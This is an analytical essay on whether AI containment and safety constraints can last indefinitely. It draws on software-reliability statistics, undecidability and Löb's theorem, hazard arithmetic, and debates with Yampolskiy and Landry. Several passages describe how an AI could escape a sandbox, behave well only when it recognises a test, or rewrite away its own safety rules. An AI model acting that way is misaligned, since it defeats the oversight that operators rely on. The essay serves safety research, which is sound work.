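To support a bound of one failure in a million per year, a developer would need about three million system-years without a failure. With software, the developer could run three million copies for one year, but copies of the same AI have the same flaws, so their failures are not independent. Suppose all the copies would escape if someone published a certain kind of flaw in their chips, and such a flaw is published about once in ten years. The copies could easily get through a year without this happening. Because they would all fail together, the test amounts to only one system-year of evidence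 about this danger.

Engineers have faced the same arithmetic in aviation, where a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. That requirement did not cover software faults, an exemption that Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered unreasonable. They calculated what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

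t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. For even odds of another billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion, or about 114,000 years. A sandbox that has held for one year would have a 50% chance of holding for a second year and a 9% chance of holding for ten more. As t increases without limit, the probability goes to zero, so on these assumptions no failure-free record, however long, supports the claim that a barrier will hold forever.

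The formula assumes that every system has some failure rate above zero, but an engineer may have reasons to think that a particular barrier has no faults at all. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and wrote that evidence of good development practice mostly bears on this "probability of perfection". Testing adds little to that probability when the alternative is a very rare failure. Suppose an engineer thinks a barrier is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in a hundred years on average. A hundred years without a failure should raise the engineer's confidence that it is perfect from 50% to 73%. If the alternative is one failure in a million years, the same hundred years raise it only to 50.0025%, so almost all of the confidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a proof.

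Past success in containing other systems is another possible source of confidence. If a method has worked n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the probability that it works the next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A laboratory that had contained ten generations of AI could therefore give itself a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, of containing the eleventh. That estimate is generous, because it assumes the eleventh generation is no harder to contain than the first ten.

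### When the record describes a different system

All of these calculations hold only if the system and its surroundings stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody then knew how to use a figure from one environment to work out the figure for another. Repairs also change the program, and a faulty repair can make it worse by any amount. Littlewood and Strigini therefore think testing can restore confidence only if the repaired program runs for a long time without failing.

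Testing and repair also give diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are fixed first. In one command and control system, the average time to the next failure was 289 units after the 40th repair and 1,054 after the 130th. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much total testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

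AI models change much faster than aircraft. If a company runs a million copies of a model and replaces it every three months, each version accumulates 250,000 system-years. Even with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 12 in a million per year, and the count starts again with the next version. Engineers in conventional fields deal with this by changing little from one generation to the next, so that trust in the old design carries over. This is hard to do with software because Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

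An AI may also gain the skill it needs to escape as it improves. Suppose a sandbox has a flaw that only an outstanding programmer could find. Every AI below that level will leave a clean record, so the record can't show whether the next version will escape.

Faster computers can now run an enormous number of tests in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this relaxes the old limit on testing time, and they never meant to set one limit for all systems. They add that confidence in the results then depends on whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. An advanced AI might also be able to tell that it is in a simulation.

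Even simple software can behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The cars could have passed that test any number of times without revealing their emissions on the road. The 3/n rule fails for the same reason if an AI behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, because its test record will be clean even if it would misbehave elsewhere.

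If the AI recognizes only some of the tests, the others still count. Let r be the share of tests that it cannot tell from real use. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/(rn) instead of 3/n. If three million tests find no failures but only 3,000 of them are convincing, the bound is one in a thousand instead of one in a million. Developers can try to raise r by building tests out of real tasks, but they also have to know what r is, and a more capable AI may notice differences that they have missed. Observing the AI in real use avoids this problem because there is no test to recognize, but developers would then discover the first failure only after it had happened in real use.

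## Can a proof of safety survive the system's own changes?

A proof about a program's code applies as long as the code stays the same. Suppose engineers prove that an AI assistant never opens a safe, and that night the assistant installs an improved version of itself. The proof is still correct, but it describes a program that is no longer running. If the new version starts work before anyone has finished checking it, it runs for a while without a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita notes that operators can close this gap by halting the system after each change until the check ends, though they lose time by doing so.

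The operators would also like to know in advance that every later version will pass. Gumbau Mezquita argues that they can know this only if the system has stopped changing.

### A rule that turns one program into the next

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule Φ that a computer can apply to any program x to get the next program, Φ(x). A system that starts as x₀ becomes x₁ = Φ(x₀), then x₂ = Φ(x₁), and so on. The definition of safety stays fixed throughout, because a definition that shifted to fit whatever the system did would certify anything. The theorem has three assumptions:

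- The next program's behaviour depends only on the present program's behaviour, not on how its text is written.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can tell for every program x whether x and Φ(x) have the same status (both safe or both unsafe). The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status, which is a property of a program's behaviour because of the first assumption. The silent program has this property and the safe program that turns unsafe lacks it, so the property is non-trivial and therefore undecidable.

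Gumbau Mezquita concludes that algorithms can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such systems are narrow rather than general. This doesn't follow, because the theorem covers all programs, including those already unsafe, while the conclusion is about programs known to be safe now.

In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every numbered request, and the rule deletes every answer except the one to request 0. The rule makes every safe program unsafe at the next step, so a forecast of "unsafe" is always correct. The theorem still applies to this rule, but only because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe today.

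With other rules, it is undecidable in general whether a safe program will still be safe after a change, but a particular system can change forever and stay provably safe. Suppose a program computes a function g, and each night the rule replaces g(n) with g(n + 1), so today's answer to request 1 becomes tomorrow's answer to request 0. Call the program safe if its answer to request 0 is even. No algorithm can predict for every safe program whether it will be safe tomorrow, because the answer to request 1 may depend on whether some other program halts. But if the system starts with g(n) = 2n, then after t nights it computes 2n + 2t. This function is different every night, but its answer to request 0 is 2t, which is always even.

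Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies if designers limit the rule to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, and says that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. This is a much weaker conclusion than saying the system must stop changing.

### Successors of every size

Melo and colleagues' proposal to build only AI that always halts faces a related objection. Someone could in principle check one finite, halting system by trying every case, but a system that changes its own program and hardware may become a finite system of any size. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a lasting guarantee would have to cover every system it could become, and that a 1950 theorem by the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot rules out such a guarantee.

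First-order logic is the language of "for every object" and "there is an object". By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list exactly the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. For any program T, we can write a first-order statement that describes a complete record of T running from its first step until it halts. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when T halts, so the statement's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when T runs forever. An algorithm that listed all such truths would eventually identify every program that runs forever, which would solve the halting problem.

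The objection holds for exhaustive checking, but Melo and colleagues mainly propose assembling AI from components that have already been proved safe. A single proof about how the components combine can cover systems of every size. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for all statements about finite systems, but it doesn't rule out proving a particular statement. A system that replaced its components with unproved ones would lose the guarantee, so something has to control which changes it makes.

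### Who supervises the supervisor?

One option is to have a second AI supervise the first, and a third supervise the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this arrangement can never guarantee safety. A supervisor weaker than the AI it supervises sees only part of that AI's behaviour, so a harmful change can hide in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to see everything is also a general AI that modifies itself, and nobody can certify that it will keep supervising correctly. Adding another AI to supervise it leaves the new one unsupervised.

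This is a good argument against stacking up AIs of the same kind and calling the result a proof. But the theorem assumes that each supervisor modifies itself, which isn't necessary for checking another system's changes. The claim about weak supervisors also assumes that they judge an AI by its behavior on a limited set of inputs. A proof checker instead verifies a proof that covers all inputs, and the AI does the hard work of finding that proof. The regress can therefore end at a short program that never changes, such as the 300-line Metamath checker, which people can examine.

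Whatever checks an AI's safety has to be somewhere the AI can't alter it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a system that can rewrite all of its own source code, and finds that any safety rule written there can be removed by some sequence of workable rewrites. The system can also rewrite the code that enforces the rule. So enforcement can be unconditional only if it comes from outside the system, through hardware, separate software or an institution.

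If a barrier outside the AI enforces a safety property, a proof of that property can survive changes to the AI. Moon and Varshney's proof treats the AI as a procedure with unspecified contents, so it covers every later version, as long as the barrier stays unchanged and remains the only way out. The AI's changes do matter for properties that depend on what the AI does, such as whether its advice is honest.

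### Letting through only good changes

For those properties, designers could use a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. As in Turing's proof, the counterexample is a program that contradicts the verdict on it. Here, a proposed new version runs the gate on its own text and does better than the old version only if the gate rejects it.

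Making the gate random doesn't help. If it gave the right verdict at least two thirds of the time, a computer could work through all its possible coin flips and take the more common verdict. That would be a perfect gate without randomness, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not an algorithm of the kind it covers.

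Safety doesn't require a perfect gate, however, since rejecting an improvement leaves the old system in place. A gate that requires a valid proof never accepts a bad change if its axioms are true. But Moser and colleagues prove that it also misses infinitely many real improvements.

Gates that rely on tests are riskier. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that a benchmark with a time limit would approve every time. In their ten-task example, the original program can solve every task but is too slow to finish any within the limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough to pass one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. This happens even though nobody designed the program to cheat and the gate compared the scores accurately each time. Moser and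 colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

Developers already use gates, or checks that must be passed before release, for ordinary software. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a platform for AI agents that gained abilities in six stages, including learning and, in the last, governing its own changes. Each stage had to pass tests the developers had written in advance, and the original safety rules had to hold unchanged. A computer also checked a model of the system to confirm that no action could bypass the controls. This is a practical way to keep old guarantees while adding features, but checking a model doesn't show that the running program matches it.

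### Does every safe change have a proof?

If every safe change had a proof, a gate that required proofs would, in principle, never reject a safe change. Omohundro claims that any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof, citing Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929. But that theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that are true in every structure that satisfies the axioms.

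Being true in every model is a stronger condition than being true. The usual axioms of arithmetic, called the Peano axioms, are meant to describe the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. But they also fit "non-standard" models, which contain these numbers plus others that are larger than all of them. No set of first-order axioms can exclude the extra numbers.

The earlier program searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and harms people if it finds one. The axioms are consistent, so in reality it searches forever and is harmless. But in some non-standard models it finds a "contradiction" at step N, where N is one of the extra numbers that no real computer will ever reach. The statement "this program never does harm" is false in those models, so the axioms cannot prove it, because they prove only statements that are true in every model.

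Gödel's two incompleteness theorems of 1931 describe this gap. They apply to any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that an algorithm can list. The first theorem is that the axioms can neither prove nor refute some statement, and the second is that they cannot prove their own consistency. Gumbau Mezquita adds that moving to second-order logic, where axioms can single out the natural numbers, doesn't close the gap, because no proof system captures all the truths of that logic.

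Omohundro's claim is therefore false as a general statement about programs, which fits Pérez-Acle's result that every reliable rulebook misses some safe programs.

Incompleteness has little effect on practical safety. It affects only promises that something will never happen, since we can settle a promise with a deadline by running the program in isolation until then. For promises without a deadline, no single set of axioms is enough for every program, but any program that engineers would want to build could still have a proof. Even the program that searches for a contradiction can be proved safe if we add the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt.

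Omohundro has a better argument that doesn't rely on Gödel. He says complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. If so, the designers of a safe one will usually have a reason for its safety, and they can try to turn that reason into a proof.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a system that may rewrite any part of itself but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function, which measures how well things are expected to go. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

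utility of switching now > utility of continuing to search.

When the machine finds such a proof, it runs the new program, which may replace every part of the old one, including the proof searcher. The proof may be easy. For example, the machine may be able to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time it takes to install the change, without calculating the exact utility of making the change or of not making it.

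A switch that passes this test is better than waiting, because the option to continue searching already includes the chance of finding something better. Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal if the axioms are consistent. The option to switch also includes everything that follows, even the changes that the new program will make to itself. Schmidhuber therefore writes that proving one change good automatically proves it good for all the later changes it affects.

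If designers replaced utility with a safety property, they would have the guarantee that permanent constraint requires. The system could then keep changing without losing its certificate, contrary to Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion. But it is unclear whether the machine could ever find such a proof, because the proof has to cover a successor that will itself act on proofs.

Researchers who build self-improving systems today mostly rely on evidence rather than proof. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces each proof with a statistical certificate and limits the total risk of wrongly accepting a change across the whole series. The paper acknowledges that this guarantee is weaker. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber) studies coding agents that edit their own code and reports that an agent's benchmark score is a poor match for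 its potential to improve itself further.

### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle for any AI that must prove its successor safe when the successor reasons as it does. The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a set of axioms that includes arithmetic and that an algorithm can list. Löb's theorem states, for any statement A:

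If S proves "if S proves A, then A is true", then S proves A.

The theorem implies that S can prove the quoted statement only for claims it can prove anyway, even though the statement looks like a harmless expression of trust in S.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A is true". Add the axiom "A is false" to S and call the result S′. Then S′ proves that S does not prove A. If S does not prove A, adding "A is false" to S cannot cause a contradiction, so S′ has proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so S′ is inconsistent, which means that S proves A.

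Suppose an AI called Alpha may act only after proving in S that the action is safe. Alpha plans to build Beta, a faster AI that follows the same rule.

1. Building Beta is an action, so Alpha must first prove that whatever Beta does will be safe.
2. Alpha cannot predict Beta's choices, but by reading Beta's code it can prove that Beta takes an action b only if S proves "b is safe".
3. To finish, Alpha needs the statement "if S proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every action b open to Beta.
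4. By Löb's theorem, S proves this statement about b only if it also proves "b is safe".
5. Alpha would therefore have to prove that every action open to Beta is safe, including those Beta would never take. Some of them are dangerous, so Alpha cannot build Beta.

Alpha has to reject Beta even though Beta is exactly as careful as Alpha. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show that Gödel machines have this problem even when they only compare a change with waiting. A Gödel machine that waits is still a Gödel machine, and it cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, it could later prove any statement, and might happen to approve the best possible action. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that switching now is strictly better.

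The obstacle also arises when one machine takes advice from another. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in S. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine cannot conclude that A is true without checking the proof line by line. Checking a finished proof is usually quick, so this is only a nuisance. Alpha's difficulty is worse because it cannot check proofs that Beta has not yet produced.

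Adding an axiom that S is trustworthy creates a stronger system, but Alpha would then have the same difficulty with a successor that used the stronger system. An axiom stating that the whole system, including the axiom itself, is trustworthy would make the system inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an AI whose only goal is that somebody presses a button at some time. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later still. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it doesn't need to press it now. It reasons the same way at every later moment, and nobody ever presses the button.

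### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way is to have a fixed checker outside the AI approve each new version. S then never has to prove that S is trustworthy, because people make that judgement once and include it in the trusted base. They can reasonably do so despite Löb's theorem, which limits only what S can prove about itself. Each version still needs a direct proof of safety, which may be impossible to produce if the version is too complicated to analyse except through its own careful reasoning.

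An AI that replaces its own checker could use a slightly weaker one each time. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that Tₙ is trustworthy. An AI that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can approve no more by this method. Starting with a higher number allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many.

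Fallenstein found a better sequence, in which each system proves that the next one is trustworthy about a limited class of statements. These have the form "for every time t, a computer can confirm that the condition holds up to t". The condition could be that the AI has not destroyed the world, if the surroundings are computable. The sequence has no end, so an AI using it can justify rewriting itself indefinitely. This matters for permanent constraint because the class includes rules such as "never open the safe". It excludes "somebody eventually presses the button", since no finite record can refute that claim. The method still needs a formal description of the world, and Fallenstein and Soares call it a partial solution.

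Other researchers change the logic. Weaver calls a statement "assertible" if it has a perfect justification, and constructs systems that prove all their own theorems assertible. These systems avoid contradiction by leaving out the step from "A is assertible" to A, so designers have to decide separately that assertibility is enough to permit an action. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two replacements.

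An AI could also reason with probabilities instead of proofs, since Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems about agents that maximize expected utility. If an agent chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once, and only its outward behaviour affects the results, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. But no powerful agent could settle all its decisions in one calculation. For an agent that decides case by case, the paper needs a further assumption that the separate decisions fit together well, which it calls "bold and unjustifiable". Probabilities also don't remove every paradox, since an earlier probabilistic system allowed the same endless delay as in the button example.

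These theorems are about whether an agent has a reason to change itself, so an agent could satisfy them and still keep a harmful goal.

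## Does any constraint fail if it must hold forever?

An AI with a 99.9% chance of keeping its limits through each rewrite will probably lose them within a thousand rewrites. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to perpetual motion and believes every attempt at a "perpetual safety machine" has this weakness.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), Fridman asks how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy civilization within a hundred years, and Yampolskiy answers with this comparison. He expects defenders to keep up for a while, but says the gap in ability eventually becomes too big because they have to protect unlimited weak points and an attacker needs only one. He makes the comparison again on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), where he also explains why he puts the chance of extinction above 99%. The figure expresses impossibility, as odds of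 zero would for building a perpetual motion machine, rather than an estimate of how often a constraint would fail.

### What the comparison assumes

*Why They Disagree* reconstructs the argument from the 2024 interview. Its main premises are:

1. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
2. Controlling superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual safety machine.
3. AI systems will keep improving, learn from the world, deal with malicious people and eventually modify themselves.
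4. An existential disaster leaves no second chance.
5. Guaranteeing safety means writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.
6. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
7. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for systems that modify themselves.
8. A self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere, so guarantees about it do not last.

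Yampolskiy's argument depends on the sixth premise, though he never states it. The second premise is a definition and the third is a forecast. Even the physics in the first is less discouraging than it sounds. Thermodynamics rules out a machine that does work forever without a supply of energy, but allows one that works for as long as somebody supplies it. A refrigerator stays cold, despite the heat that constantly leaks in, as long as it has electricity and someone to repair it. A control system can also draw on energy, spare parts and labour from outside.

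*Designing for perpetual control* tries to make the comparison more exact. A perpetual motion machine loses energy to its surroundings, while a machine that keeps learning loses its tendency to run as its designers intended. Engineers can add mechanisms to correct the drift, but the essay claims that evolutionary pressure will defeat them. That may be true, but no conservation law implies it. The essay also suggests that if only a tiny fraction of the machine's possible paths are safe, it will eventually take an unsafe one. This would follow if the machine chose its path at random. But people drive for years without leaving the road, even though only a tiny fraction of the ways to turn a steering wheel would keep them on it.

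The eighth premise is a bigger problem for limits inside an AI than for barriers around it. A proof about a barrier doesn't depend on the AI's code, so it holds wherever the AI keeps that code, provided that no computer outside the barrier runs it. As for the seventh premise, undecidability rules out a general method of checking an AI's changes to itself, but designers can restrict which changes they allow.

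The evidence for the sixth premise is historical. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) propose a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system will eventually fail. If a system hasn't failed yet, they write, "just wait longer". They point out that thieves have picked locks and emptied bank vaults, prisoners have escaped from the most secure prisons, and forgers have counterfeited money. They also list 16 AI failures, ten of them from 2015 and 2016, and see an exponential trend.

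The examples don't mathematically prove that every constraint must eventually fail. They show that every kind of barrier on the list has failed somewhere, but many individual bank vaults outlast their banks without being robbed. The AI list doesn't include how many systems were in use each year, so failures may have increased only because there were more systems. And no record of success could refute the claim that all constraints eventually fail, because a failure could always come later. Still, the history gives good reason to doubt that any barrier run by people has exactly zero risk of failure.

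Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also compare making an AI safe with making a human safe, which laws, religion and education have failed to do for thousands of years. On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy adds that society copes with unsafe people because they are all about equally powerful, so a group can restrain an individual. He is right that this would not work on a superintelligence. But the comparison leaves out methods that work only on software, such as restoring an earlier version from a backup or running a thousand copies to see whether any of them misbehaves.

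The fourth premise matters because it makes every failure final. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers catastrophic risks manageable, expects countermeasures to follow each new danger, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. According to *Why They Disagree*, LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI, but one of their basic disagreements is whether people could recover from a failure. If operators could reverse 99 out of 100 escapes, the hazard of permanent loss of control would be a hundredth of the hazard of escape.

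### How small hazards add up

A constraint's hazard in a given year is the probability that it fails in that year if it has held until then. Call the hazard in year t hₜ. The chance that the constraint lasts for n years is then

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

If the hazard is always 0.1% a year, the chance that the constraint lasts n years is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% for 1,000 years and 0.005% for 10,000. With any constant hazard above zero, this chance approaches zero over time.

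A constraint can have a good chance of holding forever if its hazard falls fast enough. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The hazards for all years add up to 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, so the chance that the constraint never fails is about 90%. It could fail in any year, but the later years add almost nothing to the risk.

If each yearly hazard is below one, a constraint has some chance of lasting forever exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite.

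If the hazards have an infinite sum, the chance of lasting forever is zero. Since 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), the chance of lasting n years is at most e^(−(h₁ + … + hₙ)), which goes to zero as the sum grows. If the sum is finite, there is a year after which the remaining hazards add up to less than ½. The chance of any failure after that year is less than ½, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. The constraint also has some chance of surviving the earlier years, since there are finitely many of them and none has a hazard of one. The chance of lasting forever is the product of the chances of surviving the earlier and later years, so it is above zero.

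So hazards have to fall fast enough, as a third example shows. Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. These hazards approach zero, but their sum is infinite.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 90% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each year | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
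| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 91% | 87% | 0 |

The constraint in the last row is certain to fail eventually, but it has an 81% chance of lasting a billion years and is more likely than not to last for 10²⁹ years. A constraint can therefore be certain to fail and still be permanent for every practical purpose. *Designing for perpetual control* concedes that no machine will outlast the universe's supply of usable energy. Permanence therefore depends on the total hazard over the time that the AI or its successors exist. A yearly hazard of one in 10,000 is low enough to give a constraint a 99% chance of lasting the hundred years that Fridman asked about.

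Yampolskiy expects the gap in ability to widen, which suggests that the yearly chance of failure will rise. Suppose it starts at one in a million and doubles every year. The constraint then has a 99.9% chance of lasting ten years but only a 27% chance of lasting twenty, and if it does last twenty, it is certain to fail the next year. Ten years without a failure would give almost no warning of the later risk.

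The hazard may also depend on the number of generations rather than years. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes an objection from a friend of the author that developers can't align an AI once and be finished, because they also have to align every successor. If each generation has a 1% chance of losing its limits, the chance that the limits last a hundred generations is 37%. A hundred generations would take a century if each AI ran for a year, but less than two years if the AI replaced itself every week.

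Hazards also come from several sources, and the total risk is at least as high as the largest one. Engineers might eliminate every software fault and still face a one in 100,000 chance each year that a future government orders them to remove the barrier. That hazard alone would cut the barrier's chance of lasting a million years to 0.005%.

### Preserving goals with copies

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make some hazards extremely small. They think it would become technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and an institution that pursues them, for millions or even trillions of years. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors want different things, but an AI doesn't have to age, and a digital file can be stored exactly. They conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent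 opponent could interrupt such an institution.

The argument relies on error correction. Suppose five computers each hold a copy of an AI's goals in a file of a billion bits. Once a year they compare their copies and reset any bit that differs from the majority. Suppose also that each bit in each copy has a one in a million chance of flipping during the year, independently of the others. The majority is wrong about a bit only if at least three of the five copies flip, which has a probability of about

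10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷.

For the whole file, the chance of an error is 10⁻⁸ a year, or about 1% over a million years. With eleven copies, six would have to flip in the same year to cause an error, and the chance of that happening in a billion years would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Keeping the copies far apart protects them against fires and earthquakes.

Even with eleven copies, the yearly hazard stays constant, so the file would eventually change. But each additional pair of copies divides the yearly hazard by at least 200,000. If the institution added a pair every century, the total hazard over all time would be finite, and the file would have an excellent chance of staying unchanged for as long as the additions continued.

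This arithmetic is sound, but keeping a file intact keeps an AI safe only if several assumptions hold. The first is that the AI's goals were right to begin with, since error correction preserves mistaken goals just as well. A dictator could use the same technique to preserve goals of their own choosing.

The goals must also be storable in a form that keeps its meaning. If an AI's goals are in a separate file that the rest of the system consults, protecting the file does much to preserve them. If they are spread through a neural network that changes as it learns, an unaltered backup doesn't stop the running system's goals from drifting. The institution could keep frozen copies of the original AI and occasionally restart one to judge whether its successors still pursue the same goals, but the restarted AI would have to understand a world that had changed a great deal since its training.

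The calculation also treats errors as independent. A random flip in one copy does not affect the others, but a flaw in the program that compares the copies could damage all of them at once. If the chance of such a flaw taking effect is one in a million per year, adding copies will not reduce it.

The last assumption is that no opponent is strong enough to destroy the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. This assumption is the hardest to grant for containment, because an AI trying to escape is an intelligent opponent. Their argument therefore supports lasting motives more than lasting barriers, since an AI that wants to keep its limits will help repair them, while one that wants to escape will look for the flaw that all the copies share.

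### Why machinery might drift anyway

The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that good motives would not last either, and Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry mentored, has defended the argument in many online debates. *Substrate Needs Convergence* defines their theory, in which the "substrate" is the physical material a system is made of. The theory predicts that general AI will gradually change under evolutionary pressure to expand itself, until the Earth is uninhabitable for biological life. Landry and Ellen claim that this outcome is impossible in principle to prevent.

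The theory covers only AI that forms a fully self-sufficient ecosystem, which would have to mine its own materials, build its own chips and repair itself without people. An AI that depends on factories run by humans is outside its scope. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out the argument in nine steps, which come down to these:

1. Self-sufficient machinery varies. It must replace worn parts and learn new code, and nothing can predict all the effects of doing so.
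2. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them to persist or multiply. These variants become more common.
3. To keep its original goals, the system would need more control over this process than any system can have.
4. The conditions that suit machines are deadly to biological life.
5. The machinery therefore remakes the Earth to suit itself, and people die out whatever its first goals were.

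This can happen without any part of the machinery intending it. Ellen cites *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. A cat eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces in the cat. Although the rat is far more capable than the parasite, the parasite redirects the rat's behaviour. Petillo adds the example of cancer, in which a few abnormal cells resist an immune system that suppresses most of the others.

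The third step, which Petillo and Ellen both call the crux, depends on an account of what control involves. A controller has to sense its surroundings, model them, simulate what might happen, evaluate the results and act, and it misses something at every stage. But selection can work through any physical effect, including those no sensor picks up.

Petillo compares two physical systems to show why the gaps might matter. The molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so engineers can predict the pressure. But when three bodies orbit one another, a tiny error in measuring their positions grows exponentially. Landry and Ellen's argument requires the world to resemble the three bodies in the respects that affect human survival. Petillo offers the comparison as an intuition and leaves it to others to prove the resemblance. When a reader asked for a link to the proof,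 the reader was asked to be patient with an unfamiliar kind of reasoning.

The fourth step is about chemistry. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Yen's summary of one of Landry's dialogues, puts most carbon reactions between −100 and 500 °C and most silicon reactions between 500 and 3,000 °C. People also need oxygen and water, which rust machines. Landry reasons that people could survive only behind a barrier between their ecosystem and the machines', and that only the machines could build one strong enough. The barrier would have to stay perfect forever, because any machines that got through a single gap could multiply without limit.

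The machines would also need a reason to maintain it. Landry argues that they would have none, since people could offer them no useful labour, ideas or help with reproduction. A critic replied to Yen that this matters only if the AI doesn't care about people for their own sake, and that researchers are trying to build an AI that does. The reply was that two kinds of beings can stay aligned only to the extent that they share a metabolism. This restates the claim in dispute without explaining why an AI's goals must follow from its source of energy.

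The difference in chemistry is weaker evidence than it appears. Chip factories already use deadly gases and furnaces hotter than 1,000 °C, and people can live near them because walls contain the danger. That would change only if the machinery grew until it left no room for people, or stopped maintaining the walls. Both depend on the third step.

Landry and Ellen claim that the sum of the hazards cannot stay small. Landry estimates that selection would destroy the ecosystem in less than 500 years, far less time than evolution took to produce people, because machines reproduce faster and can copy useful code exactly. This is a forecast about speed, which cannot be derived from logic alone.

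### Can restraint outlast selection?

Mitchell Porter debated the theory with Ellen online. He accepts that physical needs exert pressure on machines but doesn't see why that pressure must always overcome a constraint. He suggests that an AI might acquire a lasting aversion to pollution, much as infants learn from their parents to use a toilet. A civilization of AIs might also have a lasting taboo against exploiting the Earth, just as most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for many generations even though beef is nutritious.

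Ellen answers that infants depend on adults and evolved to learn from them, while a self-sufficient AI would not depend on people. Cows need much the same environment as people, and Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is a short time in evolution. Some people in India also slaughter cows despite the taboo. Ellen says restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, because a few defectors could multiply until they had destroyed everyone else.

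Ellen is right that the cow example is weak evidence about machines. Four thousand years is about 160 human generations, but machinery that replaced itself every month would go through that many in 13 years. Porter needs the example only to show that a group can resist an incentive for a long time, though, which it does. Whether machines could resist for longer depends on how well they copy their restraint from one generation to the next, and error correction would help with that.

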